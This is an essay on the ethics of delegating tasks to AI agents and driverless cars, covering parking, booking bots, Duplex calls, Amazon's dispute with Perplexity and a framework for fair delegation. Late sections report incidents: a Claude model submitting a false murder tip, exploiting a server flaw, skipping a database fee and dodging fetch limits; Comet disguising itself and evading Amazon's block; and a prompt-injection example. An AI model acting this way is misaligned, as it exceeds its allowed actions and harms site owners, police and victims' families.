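Across all trips, the average cost of parking falls from $4.66 to $0.48, and more people would drive at that price. Millard-Ball estimates how many using an elasticity of −0.3, a typical value for how strongly drivers respond to parking prices. He multiplies the number of trips by (0.48 ÷ 4.66)⁻⁰·³, which is 1.98, so 100 trips become 198. The extra driving in the table adds 8 per cent to the distance of an average trip. He adds the two effects and gets a 106 per cent increase in driving. If the new trips involve the same detours as the old ones, the increase should be nearer 113 per cent.

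This is the least certain step, because it applies a figure for ordinary price changes to a cut of 90 per cent. Studies of downtown San Francisco give elasticities from −0.20 to −0.38, which would put the increase between 65 and 145 per cent. The calculation also does not allow for car parks lowering their prices or for roads filling up. Millard-Ball presents it as an illustration of the likely size and direction of the effect, and says the effect would be smaller in a future of shared driverless taxis.

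### Would cars really circle?

Templeton (2019) replied in *No, cars won't circle around in traffic to avoid paying for parking* that the paper makes four errors and that correcting any one of them would eliminate the problem.

He says that crawling at under two miles an hour is illegal, and that California already bans driving so slowly that it impedes traffic. Such a law would apply to a single empty car driving slowly on an open road, but it fits the simulated jam badly because most cars there are slowed by the cars in front. Millard-Ball adds that it would be hard to tell a car that is just waiting from one on a legitimate errand.

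Templeton makes this point better by arguing that governments would be regulating a dozen companies rather than a million drivers. He doubts that any carmaker would risk its permission to operate by offering a "deliberately waste time" mode. A reader commented under his post that carmakers wouldn't need such a mode, because a route planner that counts parking fees among the costs of a trip will choose the slow road anyway. Templeton expected governments to ban the practice if it caught on.

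He also thinks an hour of crawling would cost quite a bit more than 50 cents, though he admitted in the comments that nobody really knew. He is probably right, because Millard-Ball's energy figures come from tests of four Nissan Leafs, which lack the computers and sensors that a driverless car needs. But at the electricity price Millard-Ball uses, each extra kilowatt adds only 12.5 cents an hour. Equipment that drew two kilowatts would bring the cost to about 73 cents, which is still a quarter of the price of parking.

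Templeton's argument that robots will park more cheaply than people do is much harder to answer. Robohub's *Robocar parking is incredibly cheap* says a small driverless car takes up under 50 square feet, while today's car parks allot about 300 per car. Even with some room to manoeuvre, four to six times as many cars would fit, because they need no space to open their doors and can move to let one another out. If such a space costs less than 50 cents an hour, as Templeton thinks it may, there is no reason for a car to circle.

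Mass circling looks unlikely, but most of Millard-Ball's forecast doesn't depend on it. When he raised the cost of circling to $1.98 an hour, cars circled on only 6 per cent of trips, but driving still rose by 112 per cent. Most of the other cars went to free street spaces, so they drove further. Cheap robot car parks would have a similar effect, because people make extra trips when parking costs them almost nothing. Templeton himself says expensive parking keeps cars out of downtown.

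### What driverless fleets do at the kerb

Nobody can yet test these predictions on private cars, because those on sale only park themselves or make short manoeuvres near their owners. Private cars may never do much waiting, because owners could earn money by renting them out instead of leaving them parked or having them circle the block. Americans spend an average of 58.6 minutes a day in a vehicle, according to *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026), so a private car is idle for most of the day and could one day spend those hours in Tesla's taxi fleet. In the paper's model, this kind of sharing can either raise or lower the number of cars people own, because some people buy a car for the rental income while others use shared cars instead of owning one.

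For now the evidence comes from driverless taxis, mostly Waymo's. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Awad Abdelhalim found that the company's cars had a passenger for only 54 per cent of the 86 million miles they drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8 as the fleet grew, but the share of miles with a passenger has stayed at 55 to 57 per cent since mid-2025. Human drivers for services like Uber do little better, with over 40 per cent of their miles empty according to an earlier estimate. The reports on Waymo's cars separate driving to a pick-up from other empty driving, but they don't show whether any car was moving to avoid a parking fee.

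The closest case to Brooks's circling car occurred in Atlanta. Residents of a dead-end street told WSB-TV that about 50 empty cars had come through between six and seven one morning (*Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*). Somebody put a child-safety sign in the road, and eight cars got stuck trying to turn round. Waymo said it had already dealt with "this routing behavior", which suggests a fault in route planning rather than a plan to save money.

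Waymo's policy is for its driverless taxis to wait at free kerbs. In Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport where travellers already compete for free parking, one resident counted six to twelve visits a day outside his house, some at one or two in the morning. Waymo told ABC7 Los Angeles, in *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026), that its cars park between trips to reduce congestion and save energy, and that this cuts empty driving. It does cut empty driving compared with circling. *On- And Off-Street Parking Strategies and Outcomes* (Fakhrmoosavi, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a shared driverless fleet in Austin and compared parking in proper spaces with idling at the last drop-off point. In the larger fleets, parking raised the empty share of driving from about 12 to 14 per cent. Because the taxis took some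 of the free spaces, other drivers also paid up to 22 per cent more to park, though the increase was only pennies per stop.

The local councilwoman said the company had agreed to stop its cars from waiting in Westchester. The resident who had counted the cars later told FOX 11, in *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic*, that they now parked a few blocks away. SlashGear's *Idling Waymo Robotaxis Catch The Attention Of Houston Police* reports that a woman in Houston said one had stood on her street for five days. The city's limit is 24 hours and the fine is $30. If an officer writes one ticket in five days, the space costs 25 cents an hour, about half what it costs to keep one of Millard-Ball's cars circling.

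The most thorough records cover illegal stopping. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. In 2024 Waymo got 589. Fleet growth explains only part of the rise, though Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) treats it as a by-product of a bigger fleet. Waymo had about 300 cars in the city in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*, or roughly two tickets per car. It now has more than 1,200 across the Bay Area. Even if all of them work in San Francisco, the 2026 pace is about six tickets per car per year. Each car may be making more trips, or parking officers may be watching them more closely.

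The most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for buses and certain other vehicles. The cars received 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf. A taxi driver who paid his own fines would have found another place to stop long before getting that many. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told reporters that the cost of a ticket, about $115 on average, is "nothing to Waymo". The company says it is working with the city on the problem.

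In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets were for tow-away zones, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). One car waited for its passenger in a disabled space outside a primary school. Another reportedly stopped across the entrance to a church car park for more than five minutes during Sunday services, so nobody could get in or out. The church incident is like Brooks's Starbucks case, except that the car didn't move for the people it was blocking.

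Templeton expected a few companies to be easier to discipline than a million drivers. The tickets so far are evidence against this, since a single company has paid for the same offence at the same address hundreds of times. The complaints partly support him. In Atlanta and Westchester, neighbours went to the television news and their council members, and Waymo said it would change its cars' behaviour. But few people will do that about a car that blocks them for half a minute.

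### Charging for time on the street

Cities often lack the power to write their own rules. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reports that more than 16 states have passed driverless-car laws that override those of cities, and that none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis on their streets in July could regulate them. Until July, California's police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving offence, because the law required a human driver to receive the ticket. Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026) describes a change that now lets them send the company a notice.

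Washington, D.C., which has not yet admitted commercial robotaxis, is considering a charge of 15 cents a mile to deter empty cars from circling, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). At a normal speed of 20 km/h, the charge would add about $1.86 an hour to Millard-Ball's figure of $2.74, making circling a poor alternative to parking. At 2 km/h, it would add only 19 cents to his figure of 48 cents. The charge would therefore increase the savings from circling slowly, and a car waiting outside somebody's house would pay nothing. Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026) reports that business and community groups proposed a fee per trip instead at a hearing in July. That fee would not apply to empty driving.

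Millard-Ball proposes charging cars for time as well as distance. Owners would pay for every minute a car occupies a public street, and separately for distance to cover pollution and other harms of driving. If a car park costs $4 an hour and circling costs 48 cents, a time charge of $3.52 makes the two cost the same. The charge has to cover parked cars too, or empty ones will wait on streets like those in Westchester. He thought the charge would be politically easier to introduce for driverless cars, because nobody owned one yet and so nobody would object to paying. Introducing it has since become harder, because the industry objected to the mileage tax at the Washington hearing.

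Collecting the money should be easier now than in 2019, when Millard-Ball pointed out that an empty car cannot feed a meter. Thirteen of Waymo's Austin tickets were for unpaid meters. The Streetsblog article proposes cameras on poles that would recognize every vehicle at the kerb, with or without a driver, so that it could be billed for its time. According to the article, the robotaxi companies are willing to pay but have no way to do so.

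A street charge would work against Brooks's circling car and the one that holds a space all day, because they do more harm the longer they use the street. It would do little about the car outside Starbucks, which can block somebody's way in a minute and be charged only six cents. It also would not protect the school line, because sending an empty car half an hour early would cost $1.76, and plenty of parents would pay that to have their child home first. Brooks expects schools to push back against the practice, and a school could do so by refusing to hand a child over to a car with no adult in it.

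## Booking, buying and telephoning by software

A parking officer can see that a car is empty and read its number plate. Whoever runs a booking page receives a name, an email address and a card number, and often can't tell whether a person typed them. Other customers can't see a program taking six places, so they can't object to it. The page has to enforce its own rules, and a program can follow most of them while taking far more than its share.

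### How a booking page puts people in order

Many restaurants release their tables at a fixed time, such as ten in the morning four weeks ahead, and give each one to whoever first submits a valid request. Ticket sellers often use a virtual waiting room for big concerts. Everyone who arrives before the sale opens gets a random place in line, later arrivals go to the back, and the site lets buyers through as fast as its checkout can serve them.

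Speed helps a program book a restaurant table, but in a ticket seller's online waiting room it helps very little compared with having extra accounts. If one entrant in ten gets through before the tickets run out, a fan with one account has a 10 per cent chance. Someone with 50 accounts will get five through on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent.

A program can also keep checking for cancellations after everything is booked. Suppose a cancelled slot stays listed for five minutes. A person who checks once an hour has a one in twelve chance of seeing it, while a program that checks every minute will always see it. Once many people run such programs, cancelled slots are taken within seconds, and anyone checking by hand always finds everything booked.

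### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Ticket resellers used all these advantages long before anyone sold AI agents. In 2016 the United States passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing a security measure or other control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or the order of its online queue. It also forbids anyone from selling tickets they knew, or should have known, were obtained this way.

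Despite its name, this rule applies to people as well as software. A group of people typing in false names could break it. A program that buys one ticket within the limit may be legal, unless it has to defeat a test meant to keep programs out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act alongside the states, brought its first cases in January 2021. It accused three New York ticket brokers of using automated software and false accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The settlements set penalties of $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

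In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. According to the FTC, the company bought 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets when the limit was six per buyer. The accounts averaged 5.6 tickets each, so every account could have stayed within the limit, and the breach is visible only when someone connects the accounts to one buyer.

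Ticketmaster is in the best position to make that connection, but it earns fees on the first sale and again when a broker resells the ticket on its site. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued the company and its parent, Live Nation, for allegedly letting brokers exceed the limits. According to their complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. If the allegation is right, the fans were relying on Ticketmaster to enforce limits while it made more money from letting brokers exceed them.

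### One table, four tables and a table to sell

People often say "using a bot" to mean any of three quite different things a program can do with a restaurant's booking page.

An agent that books one table for someone who intends to eat there breaks none of the usual norms of reserving. It may get the table because it was faster, which is a bit unfair to diners who book by hand. But people with a free morning and a good internet connection already had a similar advantage, and the restaurant gets the guest it expected.

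An agent that books four tables so that its principal can choose later breaks the norm that a reservation is a promise to come. If four restaurants have 25 tables each and 100 parties want to eat out on Saturday, there is a table for every party. But if every party's agent tries to book all four restaurants, the fastest 25 take all 100 tables and the other 75 parties get none. On Saturday afternoon the 25 parties choose where to eat and cancel their other bookings, which frees 75 tables. By then many of the other parties have bought food or made other plans. Letting 25 parties delay their choice has left restaurants with empty tables and kept people at home who wanted to eat out.

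Before software agents, people also reserved tables they might not use, but doing so took effort and some nerve. A late-cancellation fee restores some of the deterrent, but an agent can cancel an hour before the fee applies, so the fee works only if its deadline leaves time for someone else to take the table.

An agent that books to resell takes tables that its principal never intends to use. A student at Brown University told The New Yorker in 2024 that he had made $70,000 in a year by reselling restaurant reservations, some of which he had booked under false names. The restaurant offers reservations for free to people who want to eat there, and the reseller charges them. If no buyer turns up, the table may stay empty. Brennan and Jaworski hold that money doesn't spoil an otherwise acceptable act. On that principle, the basic problem is taking tables you won't use, rather than selling them,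 because taking them would be wrong even if you gave them away. Someone who books one table for herself, falls ill and sells the reservation to a colleague has not done the same thing.

New York State's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, forbids websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. The law applies to marketplaces, which are easier to find than individuals who book tables with scripts. It doesn't cover an agent that holds four tables for one diner, the practice most likely to spread as ordinary people get their own agents.

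### Driving tests in Britain

Restaurants can compete with one another, but a British learner driver can get a test only from the government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. The National Audit Office, which scrutinizes public spending, reported in December 2025 that learners were waiting an average of 22 weeks, up from about five before the pandemic. Resellers were charging up to £500 for a test that officially costs £62 on a weekday. Nearly everyone who needs a test will get one eventually, but a reseller who holds slots makes the wait longer for everyone who won't pay.

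To profit from a slot, a reseller has to book it, hold it until a buyer appears and then transfer it. The agency has made each step harder. In April 2025 it raised the notice for changing or cancelling a test without losing the fee from three working days to ten, so a reseller loses the £62 fee on an unsold slot unless he cancels early enough for somebody else to use it. In November 2025 the government announced that from spring 2026 only learners themselves could book or change a test. The government would also limit learners to two changes and restrict moves between test centres.

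These rules also restrict people who did nothing wrong. Driving instructors used to book for their pupils, which made sense because the pupil normally takes the test in the instructor's car and the instructor has to be free. The rules also affect a mother who books for a son who struggles with forms. They seem to leave little or no room for a learner's own software agent, even one that books only a single test. The agency could have allowed one booking per learner regardless of who makes it, but then it would have to distinguish a helpful mother from a reseller who has collected licence numbers.

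### When a program makes the call

Many small businesses take bookings only by telephone. In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played developers a recording of a program called Duplex phoning a hair salon and booking an appointment. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the woman who answered gave no sign of knowing it was a machine. The audience cheered. Critics said that Google had deceived her, and within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. In demonstrations that summer it introduced itself as an automated service.

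The case against requiring a program to say it is automated is stronger than it first appears. Everything the program told the salon about the appointment could be true, a real client would turn up for the haircut, and a human assistant who calls on someone's behalf doesn't describe herself either. A receptionist who hears the word "automated" may also mistake the call for spam and hang up on a real customer.

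But people treat a caller differently depending on who they think it is. The woman at the salon was patient with the hesitations because she took them for a person thinking. The program didn't need her patience, and she had no chance to decide whether to give it. If such calls became common without disclosure, she would have reason to be short with everyone who hesitated, including callers who find it hard to speak. Avoiding that seems worth the few seconds that disclosure takes.

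Since July 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while misleading others about whether it is artificial. The law covers websites and apps, so it does not seem to cover a telephone call to a salon. The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires companies to design AI systems so that people who talk to them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

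In its early years Duplex was also less automated than it seemed in the recording. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that about a quarter of Duplex calls started with a human operator, and that an operator had to step in on about 15 per cent of the others, so operators were involved in roughly 36 per cent of calls.

Several companies now offer such calls to the public. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability, and voice agents from Qwen and Honor that book restaurants and appointments. Pine AI, where Li works, sells an agent that disputes bills with companies and cancels subscriptions. The paper is about keeping an agent loyal to its principal when the person on the other end pressures it. It lists six ways an agent can fail, but does not include wasting that person's time.

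Suppose a driver asks her agent for the cheapest tyre change in town and it rings 20 garages for two minutes each. The mechanics spend 40 minutes on the telephone, and 19 of the garages get no work from it. Ringing them all herself would take her 40 minutes too, so she would probably lose patience after three or four calls, sparing the other garages. An agent that rings separately for every customer takes up more of the mechanics' time, but a service that rings once and publishes the answer for everyone could save it. Google has used Duplex in this way to check businesses' opening hours.

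Using software to wait on hold is easier to defend. Google's Hold for Me, introduced in 2020, and Apple's Hold Assist, from 2025, listen to the hold music and alert the caller when a person picks up. The employee then waits a few seconds for the caller to return to the phone. The caller takes only one place in the line, and the company chose how many people to employ. But callers whose phones do the waiting have no reason to hang up. If one in five used to hang up, and none do now, the staff have 25 per cent more calls to answer. It is hard to feel sorry for a company that relied on customers giving up, but the staff who answer the extra calls didn't make that choice.

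### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

A dispute similar to the one over Duplex has arisen on the web and reached the courts. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon in the user's own account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) complained that Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser and that Perplexity refused to make the agent identify itself. He wrote that Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

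Amazon wanted a signal in the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to describe itself. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that these strings have been unreliable for years. Websites gave worse service to browsers they didn't recognize, so makers of new browsers copied the names of established ones. Chrome's string includes the names of rivals, and the Vivaldi browser mostly sends Chrome's string. Amazon's stronger complaint is that it got no sign that software was doing the shopping. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site.

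In statements quoted by Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Amazon makes a reasonable comparison between shopping agents and food delivery apps, which work openly with the restaurants they order from. It also cites security. An agent reads a page to act on it, so a seller can hide instructions in a product description or picture, a trick called *prompt injection*. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel listing with instructions for an agent looking for the cheapest room to book a big suite instead.

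Perplexity argues in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it visits a site with your credentials and your rights. Educated Guesswork also sides with the user. Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, so Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out that has little to do with safety. If a shop can dictate in its terms which software customers use, it could also forbid ad blockers.

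The two sides' underlying disagreement is about whether a website may refuse agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. If only disguised agents get through, companies will disguise their agents. A website that wants agents to identify themselves probably has to give some access to those that do.

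The courts have mostly avoided this question. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* attributes the decision to Comet's design. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, an AI agent is not a person under the statute. The firm quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for such agents.

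This is a weak basis for a general rule, because a company could run the same assistant entirely on the customer's computer or entirely on its own servers, and neither the customer nor the shop would notice much difference.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and blocked Muse, an assistant from Facebook's owner, Meta. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) says that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by its own account, Muse doesn't identify itself either, so a site can evidently spot an agent that doesn't declare itself. On 1 December a judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims against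 Perplexity but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports.

The outcome matters little to other shoppers, because if Comet buys someone a pack of batteries, the next customer can still buy batteries. The case for making agents identify themselves is much stronger on a site that sells concert tickets or books driving tests, where a hidden agent takes a ticket or slot that would have gone to the next person. If such a site could recognize agents, it could limit each principal to one place without banning agents.

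### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Unlike Amazon, most websites don't have engineers to spot an unwanted agent or lawyers to pursue it. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on other people's sites during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

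The oddest case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes what the model wrote in the page's form: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time, and asked the police to get in touch.

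Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, and they left the model to work out which other actions might hurt somebody. A person given the same list would have known not to interfere with a murder inquiry, and might have argued that a false witness statement counts as destructive.

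Luckily, the tip was marked as spam and never reached the detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay unacceptable and reminded technology companies that these cases involve grieving families. Both can be right, since Anthropic was counting the damage that occurred, while the police were thinking of a detective who might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

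The model was practising on the police site. Nobody wanted anything from the site, yet the police and a victim's family bore the risk. When an agent books a restaurant table that it will not use, the person it acts for at least gains a choice of where to eat.

Most of the other cases involved getting around a restriction. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes how Claude exploited a software flaw on a university's server and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, quotes the company's definition: when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a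 restriction instead of stopping". The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing on the page blocked Claude from submitting it. Better respect for posted limits would stop a booking agent from opening a second account on a site that allows one table per customer, but not from reserving a table that nobody plans to use on a site that has no rule against it.

Rijo notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so nobody outside the company can work out how often this happens. Anthropic has cut live internet access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models. It says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report, but it already knew about those cases.

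## Which tasks can fairly be handed over

A test for what people may delegate to an agent has to consider both what the delegation takes from other people and how it makes them feel. An agent that books four tables for one diner takes three of them from other people. Someone who receives an apology written by an agent may feel cheated, even though the agent took nothing from anyone.

### Danaher's framework

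In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes the value of a task's result from the value of doing it. When friends split a restaurant bill, only the right sum matters, so a machine may as well work it out. A text saying you have arrived safely only needs to be true. A text saying "I love you" is harder to hand over, because the other person may care most about whether you were thinking of them when you sent it.

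Danaher gives users of AI assistants three principles. One concerns skills, which fade when a machine does the work. In an experiment he cites, people who solved a logic puzzle with on-screen hints were faster at first, but those without hints went on to make fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months later. He thinks losing a skill matters if you value it for its own sake or might have to manage without the machine. He finds tracking his spending boring and is content to let his bank's software do it. Another principle concerns autonomy. An assistant can steer its user's choices, so people should ask who built it and why, though churches and governments have steered people's choices for centuries. The last principle is to avoid using an assistant for acts that matter because of the conscious attention a person gives them.

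By these principles, the family that leaves an empty car near the venue all day does nothing wrong. They lose no skill worth having, they made the choice themselves and no relationship suffers. Danaher writes for people deciding what is good for their own lives, so he says little about strangers. A longer framework that Iason Gabriel and colleagues published in 2024 also covers risks to society, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026).

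### Hired help has always done this

People who could afford it have long paid others to run their errands. A banker's secretary books his restaurant tables and sends flowers to his sick aunt, and it would be odd to forbid a cashier to have a machine do the same. Danaher starts with the example of the accountant who does his tax return.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks delegation is wrong in itself. But some tasks were never fine to hand to hired help. Danaher borrows an example from Sandel, the critic of paid line-standing, in which a best man shows disrespect by getting someone else to write his speech, even if the speech is good.

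Whether a task can fairly be handed over also depends on how many people hand it over. If one customer in a hundred has a secretary who can ring a restaurant all morning, the other ninety-nine barely notice, but if all hundred have one, hardly anybody gets through. Hired help can also be embarrassed into behaving considerately. If a chauffeur waited across the entrance to a church car park, the congregation would complain, and he would probably move whatever his employer had told him.

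### Five questions to ask of a task

1. Does the value of the task lie in its result, or in the person's own effort or presence?
2. Does sharing something out depend on waiting being costly?
3. Would the practice survive if everyone delegated it?
4. Can the people affected object to someone who can respond?
5. Does the principal need the help because of disability, illness or care duties?

The answers don't add up to a score. If the point of a task is the person's own effort, a machine can't do it for them. Where people get something scarce by waiting for it, a person who sends a machine gets it with almost no effort and takes it from someone who spent hours waiting. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same, which philosophers call universalization, reveals harms too small to notice in a single case.

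The lack of anyone to complain to can often be fixed, for instance by putting the owner's telephone number on the robot, so it affects how to delegate a task more than whether to delegate it. The table leaves out need because need depends on the person rather than the task.

| Task | Where the value lies | If everyone delegated it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a parcel | The parcel | Lines get longer | Yes |
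| Waiting for a restaurant table | The meal | Tables stand empty while diners travel | Yes, unless the restaurant turns people away |
| Holding a parking space all day | A space nearby | Streets fill up by lunchtime | No |
| Attending a meeting | Depends on the meeting | Nobody is there to persuade | Yes for listening, no for deciding |
| Apologising | The person's own regret | Apologies prove little | Help with the words only |
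| Writing condolences | The person's attention | Letters no longer show who cares | Help with the words only |
| Visiting a sick relative | Being there | The patient sees only machines | Yes for chores, no for the visit |
| Voting and jury service | The citizen's own judgment | A few models decide | No |

### Parcels, tables, parking spaces and meetings

It is fair to send a robot to collect a parcel, because parcels don't run out, and if everyone nearby did the same, the worst result would be a longer line. But the shopkeeper needs a way to reach the person who sent the robot in case it breaks down in the doorway.

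It is harder to judge whether a robot may fairly queue at a restaurant that doesn't take bookings. Suppose every party sends a robot, takes ten minutes to arrive when a table comes free, and then keeps the table for an hour. Each table stands empty for ten minutes out of every seventy, so the restaurant serves a seventh fewer parties. Diners can avoid this by waiting nearby. The question is harder still when a popular restaurant turns people away at the end of the evening, because someone who sent a robot may get a table instead of somebody who has stood outside for two hours.

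Nobody should send a car to hold a parking space all day. If every family with tickets to an event sent a car in the morning, the keenest would soon start sending theirs the night before. Over eight hours, the car occupies a space that eight shoppers could have used for an hour each, and nobody is in it to be asked to move. Even someone who can't walk far rarely needs the space, because the car can drop her at the door and come back for her.

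Whether an agent can attend a meeting for someone depends on why her colleagues want her there. If she only needs to know what they decide, the agent can listen and report, provided the others know it is there. But an agent is no use if her colleagues want to persuade her of something, because she isn't in the room. It also seems unfair for a manager to send an agent to a meeting that her staff must attend in person.

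If everybody sent an agent, the meeting would turn into an exchange of documents, which would be an improvement for many weekly meetings. The fact that delegating would end a practice is therefore an argument against it only if somebody would miss the practice.

### Apologies and letters of condolence

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who had used AI for various tasks. Participants often thought worse of those people and of the work, and they were harshest about love letters, apologies and wedding vows. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* (Collins) mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows.

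In *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, Gonzales describes a case from the studies in which a person used AI only for ideas and feedback on an apology and was open about it. Participants still rated that person as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who had written the apology unaided. They didn't lower those ratings when the task was computer code or a dinner recipe, although they still thought the person had made less effort. The researchers conclude that people value the time and energy that go into a task, but that saving effort on a personal message also suggests the sender is less sincere and cares less.

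Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, looked at how this inference works. In their first study, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. It went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed them. Some of the messages carried a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the text. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like that, and how likely a cold person would be. From these ratings the researchers calculated

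v = w / (w + c)

where w is the rating for a warm person and c the rating for a cold one. A score of 0.5 means that the message reveals nothing about John's warmth. If a reader answers 8 and 2, the score is 0.8. If the label makes her think that a cold person might well have sent it too, and she answers 8 and 4, it drops to 0.67.

The label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In a second study, it lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. An apology written with AI is less useful for showing that John is sorry, which is the main reason for making one, though it doesn't prove that he is cold.

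These experiments compared assisted messages with unassisted ones, but for somebody who would otherwise say nothing, the relevant comparison is silence. They also used invented scenarios, and people can react differently in real relationships. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants took another person's use of AI as a sign of genuine effort. One nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. The participants were likely to be sympathetic, because they all used AI for such advice themselves. The mother's case also differs from a ghostwritten apology, because asking how to talk to your daughter takes some thought about her.

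An agent may therefore help someone find the words for an apology. It shouldn't decide by itself that an apology is due and send one, because the recipient would learn nothing about whether the principal is sorry. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for people who offer support in online mental health communities, provides some support for this distinction. Whether users felt a message was their own depended on who started and directed the writing, rather than on how much of the text the AI supplied.

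*PeerPen* also distinguishes effort that carries meaning from effort that only stops people taking part, such as working out how to begin. Many people put off letters of condolence because they don't know how to start. *Authenticity*, from the online course The Bullshit Machines, advises against using a language model to write one. That advice is right for the whole letter but seems too strict for a first sentence that gets somebody started.

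A generated condolence letter is easy to pass off as the sender's own words, unlike the verse in a printed sympathy card, which people accept knowing that a stranger wrote it. Most people don't stop to ask whether AI wrote a personal message they receive, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Most People Do Not Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was* (2026). A widow who doesn't suspect anything can't object, and the sender gets credit for care he didn't take. Senders seem to sense this. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people who imagined having AI write heartfelt messages felt guiltier than those who imagined writing them themselves.

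### Visits, votes and juries

A robot can bring a sick man soup and collect his prescription, and his daughter needn't feel guilty about sending the robot. It cannot visit him for her, because a visit consists of her being there. If she lives abroad and talks to him through a telepresence robot, she is visiting in a reduced form, since she is at least spending time with him. But chores are often occasions for visits, so a daughter who used to bring the soup and stay to talk may stop visiting once a robot delivers it.

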